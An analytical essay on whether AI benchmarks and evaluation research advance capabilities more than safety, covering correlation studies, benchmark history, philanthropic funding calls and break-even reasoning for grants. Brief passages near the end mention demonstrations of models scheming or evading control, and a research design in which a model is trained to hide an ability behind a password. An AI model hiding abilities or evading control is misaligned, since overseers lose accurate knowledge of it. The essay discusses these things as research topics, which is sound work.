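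The choice of models matters too. With five models, as in the invented table, a random ordering would give a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in 24. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small group can be, using R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. In the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores, but with 20 models the correlation was 0.16. R-Judge's official score, which gives more credit for catching unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU in the same 20. The official score is also flawed because a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

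How closely a safety test tracks capability varies with the models tested and the scoring method, so a single number can't describe it. The finding that many safety tests track capability has held up well, but the exact figures in *Safetywashing* describe one group of models from 2024.

Safety and capability scores may also be highly correlated because both improve over time. If every developer adopted better safety training in 2025, newer models would be both safer and more capable, even if neither improvement caused the other. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the main capability factor. Correcting for release date cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no change.

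Wang and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on a test of blackmail and leaking, and 0.26 on jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores from different developers differed in safety. A company's safety practices seem to affect how safe its models are, separately from how capable they are, although the data included only a few models from each company.

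### What a correlation can't show

These studies compare finished models, so their correlations can't show what a piece of research caused. The invented ethics test would have a correlation of 0.9 whether it had sped up the whole field or nobody had ever used it to build anything. The correlation therefore gives no estimate of *C* or *S*, the effects on capabilities and safety progress in the earlier calculation.

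A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a test good either, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges. A test that gave out scores at random would have a correlation near zero. AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared. It may have refused often, or tried and failed.

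The method also doesn't account for how people use a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one capability scale, which accounted for about 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. By the standard of *Safetywashing*, the time horizon is plainly a capability test. But METR wants to use it to warn people about capability, and it has to rise with capability to be useful for that.

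The correlation is therefore most informative when developers are supposed to raise the score. If a company promises to do better on ETHICS, it matters that a larger model would score higher anyway. The correlation matters much less when an auditor only wants to know whether a model has passed a threshold. Much evaluation research, such as work on error bars or auditors' access, produces no score to correlate.

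### Comparing progress before and after a benchmark

To measure a benchmark's effect on capabilities, a researcher could compare progress in a skill before and after the benchmark appeared with progress in similar skills that had no benchmark. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Suppose someone publishes a benchmark for spreadsheet work. In the year before, models improved by 10 points at spreadsheets and 8 at making slides. In the year after, they improved by 25 and 15. Then

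effect = (25 − 10) − (15 − 8) = 8 points

Of the 15 extra points seen after the benchmark was introduced, 7 probably reflect faster progress in general, since progress on slides sped up by that much without a benchmark. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count all 15 as the benchmark's effect.

The scores should come from separate tests that developers have never seen. Otherwise, training on the public benchmark could raise the score without much improving the skill. The researcher can write those tests today and run them on old models that are still available, which gives a "before" measurement even for skills nobody tested at the time. The tests should also use a different format from the public benchmark, because a model that has practised the benchmark's format would otherwise seem to have improved more than it has.

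Even then, the 8 points might have nothing to do with the benchmark. People tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress, because a test on which every model will score zero for five years isn't much use, so spreadsheet skills might have been about to improve anyway. The researcher can check whether the two skills improved at similar rates in earlier years, but that won't reveal a change that was about to happen.

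Attention is another confounder, because a new benchmark often arrives along with new customers, money and researchers. SWE-bench appeared when companies already had strong reasons to build coding models, so anyone who compared coding with a less profitable skill would attribute to the benchmark much of the progress that demand caused.

The spreadsheet benchmark may also affect how well models make slides, the comparison skill. The calculation understates the benchmark's effect if training on spreadsheets makes models better at slides, and overstates the effect on AI as a whole if researchers switch from slides to spreadsheets.

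Randomizing release dates would solve some of these problems. Someone with 20 finished benchmarks could randomly choose ten to publish immediately and hold back the other ten for a year. Expected progress and commercial interest would then be similar in both groups on average. But if yearly progress varies between skills with a standard deviation of 8 points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were about 10 points or more. The experiment would also delay ten tests that somebody might need.

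### What the history of benchmarks suggests

Historians of machine learning often give benchmarks a large role in the field's development. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, made shared tests the norm in the AI research it funded. This helped the field shift from hand-written rules to machine learning. But DARPA also controlled the funding, so researchers who moved towards methods that scored well may have been responding to the tests, the grants or both.

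ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs, is the most famous case. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4% wrong, and deep learning, the method it used, soon became the dominant approach in the field. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking.

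ImageNet made AlexNet's lead easy to see, but it is harder to say how long the field would have taken to notice that lead without the contest. The contest results began in 2010, so they can't show how quickly image recognition was improving before then, and AlexNet alone accounts for the whole jump in 2012. A before-and-after comparison would need a measure of image recognition that starts before 2010.

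*How Small is Big Enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) combines qualitative evidence with data on publications that refer to common image datasets. It finds that CIFAR-10, an open set of labelled images, had a crucial and lasting role in deep learning, partly because teachers used it to train students. This suggests that a benchmark can speed up capabilities by helping to train students, even if leading companies don't use it to choose between models. But the number of papers that mention a dataset doesn't show how many researchers would have used another one instead.

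Benchmarks may have changed the direction of research as well as its speed. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analysis to trace how benchmarking created the conditions for deep learning. They argue that the resulting focus on ever-larger models brought great achievements but held back work on problems such as explainability. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) also warns that the choice of tasks can favour some types of model over others that might have mattered more. Explainable models would help people check an AI system's reasoning, so if benchmarks did hold back work on explainability, they may have harmed safety in a way that wouldn't appear in any measure of capability.

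The study that comes closest to estimating how much progress would have happened without a benchmark concerns search engines. In 1992 the US standards agency NIST started TREC, an annual competition in finding relevant documents. Its first test collection had about 750,000 documents, while the largest in common use before then had about 12,000. NIST later commissioned *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) from the research institute RTI, which asked researchers how much web search had improved between 1999 and 2009 and how much of that improvement TREC had made possible. On average, they said TREC had made 32% of it possible. RTI also estimated that each dollar spent on TREC brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

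If a third of the progress in a whole technology came from one set of tests, benchmarks can greatly affect capabilities. But the figure is weak evidence because it averages people's opinions and has no comparison group. Of the 93 respondents in the United States, 91 had used TREC's test collections. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had influenced web search less since the early 2000s, a period that covers most of the decade in question, when its collections failed to keep up with the size of those that search companies used.

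His remark also limits what we can infer from TREC about AI today. TREC helped a small field that had no large shared tests, while leading AI companies already have dozens of their own. A new benchmark would probably do more for a neglected skill than for coding, which fits the earlier difference between small and large developers.

Ho and colleagues made a more recent comparison, though not over time. They took nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had reported scores and ten on which they hadn't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about two and a half months of progress. But dividing the benchmarks at random often produced gaps almost as large, so the difference wasn't statistically significant.

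This is some evidence that models aren't far better at the tests companies advertise than at other tests, but it doesn't show that the advertised tests had little effect on progress. If training for them makes a model better at everything, scores will rise on both groups of tests and the gap will stay small. Companies may also report the tests on which their models already do well.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare developers who used Claude Fable 5, a higher-scoring model, with other developers over the same period. It found that developers with the higher-scoring model did not get more work done. The study measures the effect of access to a better-scoring model, not the effect of publishing a benchmark, but it is still relevant to the size of any harm from publishing one. If higher scores don't lead to more work getting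 done, a benchmark that helps a company raise its score may speed up useful capability by less than the score suggests.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a benchmark on the pace of AI progress, and no other published study seems to either. Shared tests plausibly sped up young fields in the past, but we can't reliably estimate from that history the effect of adding one more test now, let alone the effect of better statistics or an audit.

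### Counting the decisions that tests change

The evidence on safety is no better. *More than Marketing?* (2024) draws on interviews with people who use benchmarks in research, product and policy work. In research, a better score was enough for a model to count as good. People in product and policy work wanted much more evidence, and one had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" a model because of a benchmark. Bad scores had more influence than good ones because they could end a project.

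If that pattern is general, benchmarks guide work on improving models more than decisions about releasing them, which would favour capabilities over safety. However, the interviews predate the release decisions of 2026, which relied more on specialised tests of dangerous abilities than on ordinary benchmarks.

Counting the decisions that a better test changed requires knowing what the company would have done without it. One way to find out is to have the company write down its plan after seeing the old test's result and before seeing the new one's. Suppose 40 models come up for release and the two tests disagree about six of them. The company changes its plan for three, but an unrelated incident would have forced one of those changes anyway. The new test therefore changed two decisions out of 40, or 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 17%.

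Nobody outside a company can make this count from public announcements. For example, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra after tests, expert judgement and the Hugging Face incident, and outsiders can't tell which of them was necessary. Companies may publicise the warnings they acted on but not the ones they ignored. They may also fix a problem during development without publicly reporting the test that revealed it.

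An experiment with officials would be easier to run. Researchers could give 200 officials a report on the same imaginary model and ask whether they would allow its release. Half the reports would contain results from a flawed test, and half would contain results from a repaired one. The researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points in approval rates between the two groups. The answers would show how officials react to better evidence in a hypothetical case, without pressure from a company's lawyers and competitors.

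Even an accurate count of changed decisions wouldn't measure risk. Delaying a minor update by a week and withholding a model that can attack power stations would each count as one decision. Someone would still have to estimate how much harm each decision prevented, and subtract the benefits lost when a test wrongly held back a safe model.

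## What safety funders have funded and how they should choose

Funders have had to choose without such a count. In the largest case, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in November 2023 for benchmarks of AI agents. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. It also ran a companion call for other ways to study and forecast the effects of language models.

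The foundation hoped to settle a dispute between experts who expected agents to outperform human professionals at almost any task within five to twenty years and others who expected a modest effect on a few industries. Most benchmarks at the time consisted of short, self-contained questions, so both sides could look at the same scores and keep their opinions. A good new test would worry the sceptics if models did well and reassure the worried experts if models did badly.

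The foundation prioritized construct validity, which in practice meant tasks from real jobs. It wanted the hardest tasks to take a typical expert at least a few hours and to have obvious consequences. One example was Mustafa Suleyman's idea of telling an AI to make a million dollars. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, for instance through partial credit. To get these qualities, it would accept human graders, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and tests with only ten or twenty tasks.

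The foundation would not pay for projects to build better agents. It also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or have good values, so it funded only tests of capability. This makes sense for a safety funder if the aim is to warn people about what models can do. The foundation accepted that such tests might speed up dangerous AI but thought the benefits were greater. The slides for its webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, add that researchers could keep some benchmarks private to reduce the risk.

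### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra, who led the two calls, expected them to bring superhuman AI closer but thought they were worth it. When many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic person tends to take it, even if most of the others think it's a mistake. Cotra worried about this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, so in 2023, before launching the calls, she asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years whether the project would do more good than harm.

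Of the 30 people who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and none chose "negative". Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea at once, 11 felt torn, and three disliked it or had no strong instinct. Twenty-five rated the independence of their own views at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Four respondents let Cotra publish their reasons:

- Nate Soares had no idea whether the project was good. He saw a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security and miss the real issues. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appeared, and would rather see people work on hard limits to capabilities now.
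- Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much advanced agent research the money would pay for. A $5 million training run on a large variety of games seemed bad to him, while smaller fine-tuning runs under $1 million were probably fine. He was more confident that slowing AI down is good, and that people should talk openly about existential risk.
- Jonathan Uesato was positive, and even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, which he thought were easier to interpret and less aligned with advancing capabilities in general.
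- Daniel Kokotajlo was positive, and as confident as he ever gets about AI strategy. But he put the chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time at about 50%.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the project, 25 of the 47 people Cotra asked would still have favoured it. The survey is good evidence that she wasn't acting against the views of most of them. It is weaker evidence about the wider field, because she chose the sample herself and told respondents her own view before they answered. She did try to include academics, company staff, policy people and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where sceptics of evaluation are common. One respondent was her husband, Paul Christiano, who had guessed that the benefits of sharing capability information were 5 to 10 times the harm.

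The survey asked people to ignore opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the foundation could have done with the same money and staff. So it is evidence that funding the benchmarks was better than doing nothing, but not that it was the best use of $25 million. Kokotajlo's answer shows how much those two judgments can differ. And the respondents judged a draft plan, so they couldn't know who would get the grants.

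### The dispute over Princeton's grant

Several of the grants paid for tests of how well AI models can hack. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford University $2,937,000 for one such benchmark and New York University $2,077,350 for another. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* lists a further $265,000 under the same call, awarded nine months after the call closed. Open Philanthropy also gave a team at Princeton $863,143 to measure AI research ability.

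Two other grants drew more criticism. In July 2024 a forum user complained in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (defun, 2024) that Open Philanthropy had funded professors who build agents. It had given Princeton $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the award to May 2024. Open Philanthropy had also given Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based office work led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company whose main project was an open-source coding agent.

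The foundation had expected the objection. At the webinar, a staff member said that teams would need to build a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but that they should put most of their effort into measurement.

One commenter on the complaint thought it can be good to pay someone who does both helpful and harmful work to do more of the helpful work, especially when the funder can easily check the result, as with a benchmark. He expected a new benchmark mostly to replace another target developers would have aimed at, while giving everyone else information they would otherwise lack. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants, because projects like these are often underwhelming. Another commenter thought $1.5 million was too much if it drew one more academic into AI safety, but a bargain if it drew ten.

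Later events give the complaint some support. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to make training tasks for coding agents. The method uses an AI model or a simple program to break a working software project, and keeps the changes that make the project's own tests fail. A model then writes a bug report. This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. An open model trained on about 5,000 successful solutions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 33.4 points higher than before the training.

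Yang and colleagues say they released the data to encourage stronger open-source agents. Several of them worked at Princeton, and they thank Narasimhan for discussions. They credit Open Philanthropy and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding, but don't say which grant they used. They also introduced a benchmark of 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, and Open Philanthropy may have paid for only that part. But money for a benchmark frees other money for training data, so it doesn't matter much which part the grant covered.

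The damage was probably small. Yang and colleagues list six other open sets of training tasks for software engineering. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), models trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than models trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set. The foundation's money also paid for benchmarks. The Carnegie Mellon benchmark had appeared by December 2024 as *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which credits an Open Philanthropy grant.

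### What changed in 2025

The foundation opened a new funding call in early 2025. The forum post announcing it, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, lists grants of $200,000 to $5 million and a deadline of 1 April. Coefficient Giving gives more detail on the criteria.

| | 2023 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Work it would fund | Benchmarks for AI agents | Benchmarks for AI agents, the science of evaluation, and access for outside evaluators |
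| Abilities to test | Any that could affect the world on a large scale | Those needed for a specific route to global catastrophe |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Ideally days or more for a world-class expert |
| Grading | Partial credit, with human graders if necessary | Partial credit if possible, with automatic feedback as a bonus |
| Private tasks | An option for risky benchmarks | Required for part of each test |

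The software and office benchmarks would have been harder to fund under the 2025 criteria, which favor tests of hacking over tests of general coding. That fits Uesato's view that tests of dangerous abilities are the safer choice. The new call also asks for tests that can "rule in" a risk, where a high score would be strong evidence of an ability to cause serious harm. Funding these tests is sensible because failure on a test is much weaker evidence than success.

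But evaluations more closely linked to catastrophe don't necessarily advance capabilities less. The first ability on the 2025 list is AI research, which the foundation notes developers have strong economic reasons to improve. The grading criteria also suit training, because partial credit can give a model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. The 2023 call allowed a few tasks with human graders, which would have been worse training material. The foundation was aware of the general problem, since it also invited guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into targets for optimisation.

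The two new areas, science and access, suggest that the foundation no longer saw a shortage of tests as the only problem. A week before the deadline, one of its staff wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that the foundation had received many strong benchmark proposals, but that plenty of easy work remained in the other two areas. Researchers seem to prefer building benchmarks, so a funder that just picks the best applications will tend to fund more benchmarks than it would commission.

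UK and US government institutes used two benchmarks funded by the foundation's earlier grants, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This shows that the tests reached the right people, but not that they changed any decision. A critic of the 2025 announcement claimed that tests like Cybench could not support any conclusion relevant to decisions. A staff member replied that such results are already one input to companies' policies and governance proposals, but conceded that the tests would have to be harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

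### Other funders and newer money

By 2026, Coefficient Giving was offering to fund whole new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. *Open Thread 451* gives the amounts as up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the foundation also gave $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. A benchmark could not have done that investigation, which is an argument for paying to keep skilled investigators available.

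Other funding calls are smaller. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do, including as independent evaluators. The developer Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists measuring and forecasting risk among the promising directions. Zvi's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes a platform where donors share expert advice about where to give, with about $20 million expected in its first round.

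Much more money may follow. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Chen (2026) writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had listed its shares by late November. Chen asks how likely the leading companies are to lose some 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that existing safety donors are also heavily exposed to AI. An evaluator that depends on such donors could lose its income just as a struggling company starts to cut corners on safety. Holding several years of funding in reserve would make the evaluator safer.

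### Four questions about a grant

A funder who can't measure whether a project would help safety more than capabilities can still ask whether a developer would pay for the research anyway, whether somebody can train a model on it, which decision it would change, and who gets it first. The table gives answers for the main kinds of evaluation research. All the entries are judgements, and someone who knew what companies spend privately might change several of them.

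| Kind of work | Would a developer pay? | Can a model train on it? | Decision it could change | Who gets it first? | Case for safety money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General task sets, such as coding or office work | Yes | Yes | When governments start to prepare | Everyone | Weak |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | In part | Yes, if public | Whether to restrict a model | Evaluators, if private | Strong |
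| Audits and repairs | For commercial skills | Often, once repaired | Whether to trust a score | Whoever the auditor tells | Medium |
| Validity theory | Rarely | No | Which tests a law can cite | Everyone | Medium |
| Statistics | Yes | No | Close calls near a threshold | Everyone | Weak |
| Elicitation | For products | Indirectly | Whether a failed test is reassuring | Evaluators, if private | Medium |
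| Forecasting | To choose training runs | No | When to add safeguards | Everyone | Medium |
| Access for outsiders | Rarely | No | Whether a release waits for a check | Auditors and regulators | Strong |

General task sets are a poor choice for safety funders because other people now pay for them. Zhou and colleagues thank NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, Intel and two US government agencies for supporting their work. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another agent benchmark, had help from the data companies Snorkel AI and UniPat AI. Some of this is general support for academics rather than payment for a particular test, and such money may have been harder to find in 2023. But a safety funder who pays for a coding benchmark today is probably paying for something that someone else would have funded. The prices paid for FrontierMath and Mechanize are further evidence of this.

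Tests of dangerous abilities also have some commercial backing, since companies need them for release decisions. But a company has a reason to prefer a test that its model will pass, so funding an independent test adds more. Biology tests have a better claim to safety funding than hacking tests, because customers buy hacking skills for defence and developers will train models to have them. In both fields, the funder can require that a government institute gets the test months before anyone else.

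Audits rate higher when a law or a company's safety policy relies on the test being audited. A popular coding benchmark doesn't need donor money for repairs, but a faulty biology test could stay in a safety policy for years. Validity theory gives developers little to train on, and it could stop a legislator from citing a test that measures how answers are formatted. Validity theory still rates only medium because good theory can take a long time to reach legislators. Statistics rates lower because the basic methods are old and large companies can hire people who know them. A small grant to adapt those methods to long agent tasks could still be good value, particularly for auditors with few staff.

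Elicitation research is the hardest to classify as mainly helping safety or capabilities. The foundation's staff member wanted someone to measure how much tools, prompts and fine-tuning improve a model's results. A commenter worried that this would significantly advance capabilities as a side effect, and would have preferred to trace how an old model's best performance rose as people discovered new techniques. The staff member replied that only work on leading models shows how high scores can go now, and doubted that outsiders would speed up capabilities much, but could see a case for keeping the methods private.

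Funders worried that evaluation research will advance capabilities could start with a design that avoids much of this risk. Researchers train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then test which techniques recover the ability without it. Because they know in advance what the model can do, they can learn how far to trust each technique without having to get better performance from a leading model.

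Developers will pay for forecasts of which training run will produce the best model, so safety funders should instead fund forecasts of when models will gain dangerous abilities.

Research on access does best on all four questions. One project on the 2025 list would let evaluators confirm which version of a model they are testing without seeing its internal parameters. Something like this could have helped the AI Security Institute when it was unable to test the final version of GPT-5.5. Another project would work out how much auditors need to know about a model's training before they can judge a safety case. This research gives developers little to train on, and the results go straight to evaluators and auditors. Its weakness is that a company can ignore even a good procedure unless a contract or a law makes it cooperate.

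### How often institutions must act

Suppose a piece of evaluation research produces benefits worth five times its costs if institutions act on it, and nothing if they don't. The costs include the grant and any harm from faster capabilities. If *q* is the chance that institutions act, then

net value = 5 × *q* × cost − cost

The project is worth funding only if *q*, the probability that institutions do something they wouldn't have done without the research, is above 20%. If *q* is 10%, a project that costs $1 million returns $500,000.

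Because of opportunity cost, evaluation research has to return at least twice its cost if the funder could put the same resources into something else that does.

| Benefits when institutions act | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed to match an alternative that returns twice its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the cost | 50% | 100% |
| 5 times the cost | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times the cost | 10% | 20% |

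Cotra asked her respondents about the middle column, but a funder with a limited budget needs the last one. Soares's doubts were mostly about *q*, since he expected people either to ignore the warning or to have no good response to it. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, but it is probably higher for tests that a company has already tied to a release decision than for general benchmarks, where there are more steps between a score and an action.

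The example also assumes that if no one acts on the results, only the money spent on the work is lost. If an ignored warning makes the next one easier to dismiss, or a weak test reassures people who should worry, the project also does harm. If that harm is as large as the project's cost, the project breaks even when 5*q* − (1 − *q*) = 1, and the chance needed rises from 20% to 33%.

### Advocacy, demonstrations and alignment research

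Advocacy can raise *q*, the chance that institutions act. Suppose a funder is considering ten $1 million evaluation projects with the same fivefold benefits, and *q* is 15%. The projects would return $7.5 million for $10 million, so the funder should turn them down. If a campaign for binding rules raised *q* to 30%, they would return $15 million, and the campaign would be worth funding at any price below $5 million, even if the rules did no other good. This supports funding advocacy and evaluation research together more than it supports choosing between them, because a rule that requires testing needs tests. The essay against evaluation regimes reaches a harsher conclusion only because it puts *q* close to zero without new laws.

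Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks well-spent political donations could help presidential candidates find a way to talk about AI safety and encourage a divided Congress to act. But he counts only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington, most of them committed to similar tactics. If newly rich AI employees all give to these few, he expects opponents to mobilise and politicians to avoid the subject, so he would rather build a wider range of organisations first. *Open Thread 451* points out that some partisan groups and candidates can't take certain institutional money and need small donations, so a large foundation may be unable to fund the campaign that would help most.

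Public demonstrations of what AI systems do are cheaper. The staff member's list of projects includes clear, accurate demonstrations of agents doing difficult benchmark tasks, and realistic ones of models scheming or evading control. A legislator may learn more from watching an agent break into a test network than from seeing a score of 63%. But a demonstration shows what happened once, usually in a case that somebody chose for its effect. It works best alongside a measurement of how often the same thing happens, and without that number it deserves as much suspicion as a company's product video.

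Direct alignment research has the simplest case for funding, because an evaluation can reveal that a model deceives people, but someone still has to find out how to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for such work. It made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Individual projects typically get £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. It argued that outside teams should study ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods don't scale, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

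OpenAI already pays for some of this research, so funders again have to ask whether someone else would have funded it anyway. The same break-even calculation also applies. If an alignment project has a 5% chance of producing a method that works, and developers would adopt that method half the time, the benefits of success must be more than 40 times the project's cost. A method that kept very powerful systems under control could easily be worth that much, but researchers would need good evaluations to know they had found one.

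People's time may also matter more than money. If Berger's forecast is even roughly right, safety funders will soon have more money than they can spend well, and a million dollars for a benchmark will displace very little. People who can build a sound test will still be scarce. A funder should then ask what each applicant would otherwise do. Safety research loses a lot if a good alignment researcher leaves that work to write another coding benchmark, but little if someone who would have sold training environments to AI companies spends the year working for auditors.
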